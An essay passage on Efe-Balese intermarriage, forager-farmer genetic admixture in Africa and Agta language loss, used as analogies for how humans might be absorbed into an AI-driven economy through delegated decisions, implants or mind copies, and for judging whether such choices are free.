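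Other girls join the village informally. Efe girls often go there to get food, and some stay with their father's partner for days or weeks. They can return to camp at any time, and many do, but the longer a girl stays, the more likely she is to attract a Balese husband.

The Balese trace descent through the father, so the children of Balese men and Efe women are fully Balese. Nobody seems to look down on them, and the daughters bring as high a bride-price as any other Balese bride. Among the married Balese whose mothers' origins Terashima could establish, 36% had an Efe mother.

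Efe genes can therefore spread through a village in which everyone counts as Balese. Suppose 28% of the mothers in each generation are Efe, as in Andiri, and the other parents all come from the village. The villagers' ancestry would be 14% Efe after one generation, 26% after two and 53% after five, or about 150 years.

Terashima warns that Andiri may be an extreme case. In Mangala, the other area in the study, about a quarter of wives were Efe, but the rate surely varies among Balese groups.

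### Who gained and who lost

The Balese husband gained a wife, and the man who had raised her gained a bride-price and an alliance with another family. The Efe father had been able to marry even though he could not afford to. Balese villagers said the women gained too, because the village had a higher standard of living. Terashima does not report what the wives thought.

Efe men of the next generation had fewer women to marry, and some may have stayed single. Efe families received a marriage payment only once, and it did not usually include food. They tended not to ask their Balese brothers-in-law for food, and got their regular supply from their trading partners instead. Terashima suspects that asking their brothers-in-law would have forced them to admit that they were giving women in exchange for food. Terashima argues that food and marriage were still part of one system, in which farmers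 kept feeding the Efe and the Efe allowed women to leave.

The Efe population could shrink even while Efe women's descendants multiplied. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each Efe woman has 1.2 daughters who grow up, and a quarter of those daughters marry into villages. Each generation in the camps would then have 0.9 women for every woman in the previous one, and the number of women there would halve in about 165 years. If every daughter stayed, the number would grow by 20% a generation.

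### Mixing elsewhere in Africa

Two studies found that foragers and farmers in Cameroon each have some ancestry from the other group. *Patterns of Ancestry, Signatures of Natural Selection, and Genetic Association with Stature* (Jarvis, Scheinfeldt and colleagues, 2012) examined three foraging peoples and three neighbouring farming peoples. *The impact of agricultural emergence on the genetic history of African rainforest* (Patin, Siddle and colleagues, 2014) covered a much larger area that included the same six peoples. The table gives each people's average share of ancestry from the other group.

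| People | Ancestry measured | Jarvis and colleagues | Patin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakola foragers | Farmer | 27% | 20.5% |
| Baka foragers | Farmer | 35% | 6.5% |
| Bedzan foragers | Farmer | 49% | 38.5% |
| Lemande farmers | Forager | under 1% | 7.3% |
| Tikar farmers | Forager | 2% | 9.6% |
| Ngumba farmers | Forager | 7% | 15.7% |

The estimates for the Baka differ more than fivefold. They depend on whom the researchers sample and how many ancestral populations they assume, which was two in the first study and three in the second. The direction of mixing is more reliable. Patin and colleagues used a method that does not rely on these ancestry shares and estimated that the rate of mixing from farmers into foragers was on average 8.8 times the rate in the other direction.

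This can happen even though forager women marry farmers more often than farmer women marry foragers. If a forager woman has a child with a farmer and raises it in her own camp, farmer ancestry enters the forager population. Equal migration in both directions also changes the smaller population more. If ten people move each way between 1,000 foragers and 10,000 farmers, the newcomers make up 1% of the foragers but only 0.1% of the farmers.

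The ancestry of living foragers also reveals little about the people who left, whose descendants are among the farmers. Even a small share of ancestry adds up in a large population. More than 40 million South Africans speak Bantu languages, which farmers brought to the region. *Genetic substructure and complex demographic history of South African Bantu speakers* (Sengupta, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) found that these speakers' ancestry from the San and from Khoekhoe herders ranges from about 1.5% among the Tsonga to 20% among the Tswana. More of it came through women than through men, as in Andiri. If the average is 10%, these South Africans carry as much San and Khoekhoe ancestry as four million people with no other ancestors, while only around 100,000 San are alive today.

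Foragers left fewer descendants in some places. *Whole genomes from Angola and Mozambique inform about the origins and dispersals* found that 99% of the ancestry in its Angolan sample and 97% in its Mozambican sample was related to Bantu-speaking farmers. The small remainder could mean that farmers killed or drove out most of the foragers, or that farmers absorbed the foragers but greatly outnumbered them.

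Foragers and farmers can also live beside each other for a long time without much mixing. Farmers entered the central African rainforest about 3,000 to 5,000 years ago, but Patin and colleagues date most of the mixing to the last 1,000 years. They suggest that strong cultural barriers to intermarriage kept the two groups apart. However, their main dating method assumes a single episode of mixing. *Dense sampling of ethnic groups within African countries reveals fine-scale genetic structure* used a method that can detect several episodes, and found mixing among the ancestors of Congolese people around 560 BC and again around AD 1260. Intermarriage may have begun much earlier than Patin and colleagues' dates suggest, though probably on a smaller scale.

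### When a people outlasts its ancestry or language

A people can take in many outsiders and remain separate. Patin and colleagues estimate that the Bongo foragers of eastern Gabon have 53% farmer ancestry. The BaTwa of Zambia, who live mainly by fishing and hunting, have even more. *BaTwa populations from Zambia retain ancestry of past hunter-gatherer groups* (Breton, Barham and colleagues, 2024) found that only 19% of one BaTwa group's ancestry and 31% of another's resembled that of African foragers. Both groups speak Bantu languages, and some BaTwa now farm. Their neighbours still regard them as different and marginalise them, and BaTwa people hesitate to identify themselves as BaTwa in front of farmers. They have lost much of what once distinguished them, but they have not gained the acceptance that Efe women's children had in Andiri.

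Language loss and intermarriage do not always go together either. In southern Africa, according to Patin and colleagues, foragers mixed with farmers soon after they met but kept their own languages. In central Africa, extensive mixing came late, yet every foraging people adopted a farmers' language. Some older words probably survived the change. In *Deep history of cultural and linguistic evolution among Central African hunter-gatherers*, Padilla-Iglesias, Blanco-Portillo and colleagues (2024) compared musical instruments and their names among ten foraging peoples. They found 23 names that at least two of the peoples shared, including 15 that none of their farming neighbours used. For example, Efe women in the east play the same two-stringed musical bow as Aka and Baka women over 2,000 kilometres away, and all of them call it *ngbídí* or something similar.

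Groups with more similar forager ancestry also tended to have more similar instruments, whereas similar farmer ancestry made no difference. With only ten peoples to compare, this is modest evidence that the instruments predate the farmers' languages.

Intermarriage can end a family's use of a language in one generation. Casiguran Agta women who married lowland men moved away, and none of their children grew up with Agta as their mother tongue. Children in the remaining Agta families still learned the language when Headland wrote in 2003, but it was changing fast. Agta speakers switched to Tagalog when lowlanders were present and borrowed hundreds of Tagalog words. Younger people no longer knew many words for forest plants, types of deer or parts of the bow and arrow. Headland expected that in 60 years, their descendants would be unable to understand stories recorded in the 1960s. The Agta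 did not seem concerned about how much the language had changed, or even aware of it.

Another Agta group, on the Dicamay River, disappeared along with its language. In 1974, Headland searched for its speakers and found only three Agta. They were orphans whom settlers had adopted in early childhood, and they knew no Agta language. Some local people whispered that settlers had killed a number of the others. The three orphans had not chosen to join the larger population.

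### How could people join an AI economy?

AI systems do not marry or have children, so humans could not be absorbed the way foragers were. But people could hand their decisions and culture over to AI systems, connect their brains to machines, or have computers run copies of their minds. The table shows what would continue in each case.

| | Individuals | Descendants | A separate society | Control over its affairs |
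|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems make decisions and culture | Yes | Yes | Yes, but with a culture made largely by AI | Little, if people stop overruling the systems |
| Implants connect brains to machines | Yes | Yes, born without implants | Only if users keep a life apart from the AI economy | Shared with whoever maintains the implants |
| Computers run copies of minds | Disputed | No new biological ones | Possible among the copies | Depends on who controls the computers |

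#### Handing over decisions and culture

This is already possible in 2026. People ask AI systems for medical and legal advice, have them write letters and songs, and let them carry out long tasks without supervision. Each person may benefit, even if people as a group gradually lose influence over how society works.

Suppose an AI system gets 90 of 100 business decisions right and a manager gets 80 right. By following the system's advice, the manager makes ten more good decisions. After ten years without practice, the manager might get only 60 right, so returning to human judgement would then mean 30 fewer good decisions instead of ten. A company that refused the advice from the start would have kept its managers' skills, but it might have lost its customers to competitors.

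The Agta's shift away from their language is a closer parallel to this than the marriages in Andiri. They spoke Tagalog where it was useful and their children learned what they heard, so no one had to decide to give up the Agta language. Children who learn most of their stories, jokes and opinions from AI systems could likewise grow up in a culture that their grandparents barely recognise. Much of that culture would still come from humans, because AI systems learn from human writing, but that origin would not give people control over it, just as the Balese's Efe ancestry gave the Efe no control over them.

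#### Implants

No brain implant yet gives a person an AI system's abilities. Existing implants mainly treat disability and disease. In a University of California, Davis, trial published in 2024, a man who had largely lost his speech to a nerve disease used an implant to speak through a computer. The system identified about 97% of his words correctly, at around 32 words a minute. Ordinary conversation runs at about 150 words a minute, so a healthy person can communicate with an AI system faster by talking than by using an implant like this one.

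If such an implant became possible, people might want it to keep a job or follow what AI systems were doing. Refusing would become harder as more people accepted. An accountant without an implant could still find clients while few others had one, but once nearly all did, clients might expect work at a speed that accountant couldn't match.

An implant also makes its user dependent on the maker. The American company Second Sight stopped producing its retinal implants in 2019 and nearly went bankrupt the following year. This left more than 350 blind people with implants that the company no longer properly supported.

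Cochlear implants, which let many deaf people hear speech, have already caused a dispute over absorption. Most deaf children have hearing parents, who often choose an implant before the child can have an opinion. The child may find it easier to take part in the hearing world, but signing communities lose a likely member. In 1991, the US National Association of the Deaf condemned the approval of implants for children, though by 2000 it accepted them as one option among several. Children with implants can also learn to sign, so the device does not force them to leave the signing community.

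#### Copies of minds

As of 2026, nobody can copy a human mind. In 2024, researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 nerve cells. A human brain has about 86 billion, some 600,000 times as many. Even a complete human diagram would not record everything that affects how the cells behave, and nobody knows how much of the missing information a copy would need.

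Philosophers disagree about whether a copy would be the same person. Those who believe it would be the same person might see copying as a way to survive. Someone with a month to live would lose little by trying, even if the scan destroyed the brain. A healthy person would risk far more, but might still try it to live longer or think faster.

Widespread copying could hurt the people who remained biological. Copies would need chips and electricity instead of food, so they would have less reason to vote for keeping farmland free of solar panels. The copies would also face the same wage problem as other workers, because an employer who needed more labour could run more copies. Whoever controlled the computers could pause or alter the copies.

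### Loss of a people or a free choice

One view is that absorption destroys something valuable even if every individual does well. Headland compares the loss of a language to the burning of a library. The Casiguran Agta had at least 603 names for plants, and Headland and Reid drew on their language to work out how long foragers and farmers had been in contact. When a people disappears, later generations also lose the chance to belong to it.

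The other view is that a people exists for its members, who may have good reasons to leave. An Efe woman who married a farmer may have avoided years of hauling heavy loads between the village and the forest. Making her stay would have sacrificed her interests to preserve the group. If people live longer or better by joining machines, it is hard to see why they should give that up to keep humanity as it is.

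But even when leaving is good for those who go, it may harm those who stay. Suppose a minority has a school that needs at least 40 pupils and has 50. If the families of eleven pupils move away for better jobs, the school closes. The families who left did nothing wrong, but the other 39 children lose their school without having chosen to. Efe men in Andiri who could not find wives were in a similar position. Humans who refused implants or copying could also become too few to run hospitals, support farms or win elections.

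A group can try to compensate those who stay without stopping anyone from leaving. The eleven families might pay towards the school for a few years, or a government could lower the minimum number of pupils. Forbidding the families to move would protect the school but restrict their freedom.

### How to tell whether a choice was free

The people who make a choice should be the ones whose lives it changes. By this test, the Efe girls who stayed in the village informally had more freedom than girls whose fathers owed them to a Balese man. A girl called Akubeli, who was living with a Balese man named Kapita in 1985, could not have agreed to the bargain that led to his claim on her, because it was made before she was born. Kapita's uncle had paid an axe and ten arrows to settle a dispute for his Efe partner, and had received a claim to one of the partner's daughters in return. That daughter later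 married a man who had not paid her bride-price, so the uncle acquired her daughter, Akubeli, and passed his rights to Kapita.

People also need to be able to return to their old way of life. Girls who visited the village could return to camp, but the Balese said that a girl who had grown up in the village could no longer live in the forest. A person who relies on AI advice might be able to relearn old skills, and surgeons can remove some implants, but someone whose brain is destroyed in a scan cannot go back.

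A choice is also less free if the alternative is hunger. Marriages between the Mbuti and neighbouring farmers offer some evidence of this. An anthropologist saw a strong tendency to intermarry in the 1930s, but such marriages were infrequent by the 1980s, after meat traders had made the Mbuti less dependent on the farmers. Terashima thinks this independence partly explains the decline. If so, some of the earlier marriages may have depended on the farmers' control over food. However, the Mbuti also had fewer reasons to visit the villages, so women may have married fewer farmers because they met fewer of them.

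Researchers could test for such pressure in an AI economy by giving a secure income to randomly chosen people and comparing their choices with other people's. If 30% of people without the income accepted an implant but only 5% of those with it did, financial insecurity would explain about five in six of the acceptances among those without it. If the rates were equal, money would be an unlikely explanation, though people might still feel pressure from family or employers.

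It would also help to ask people afterwards whether they were glad of their choice. A copied mind's answer would be weaker evidence than a living person's if the company running the copy could have altered the copy's desires.
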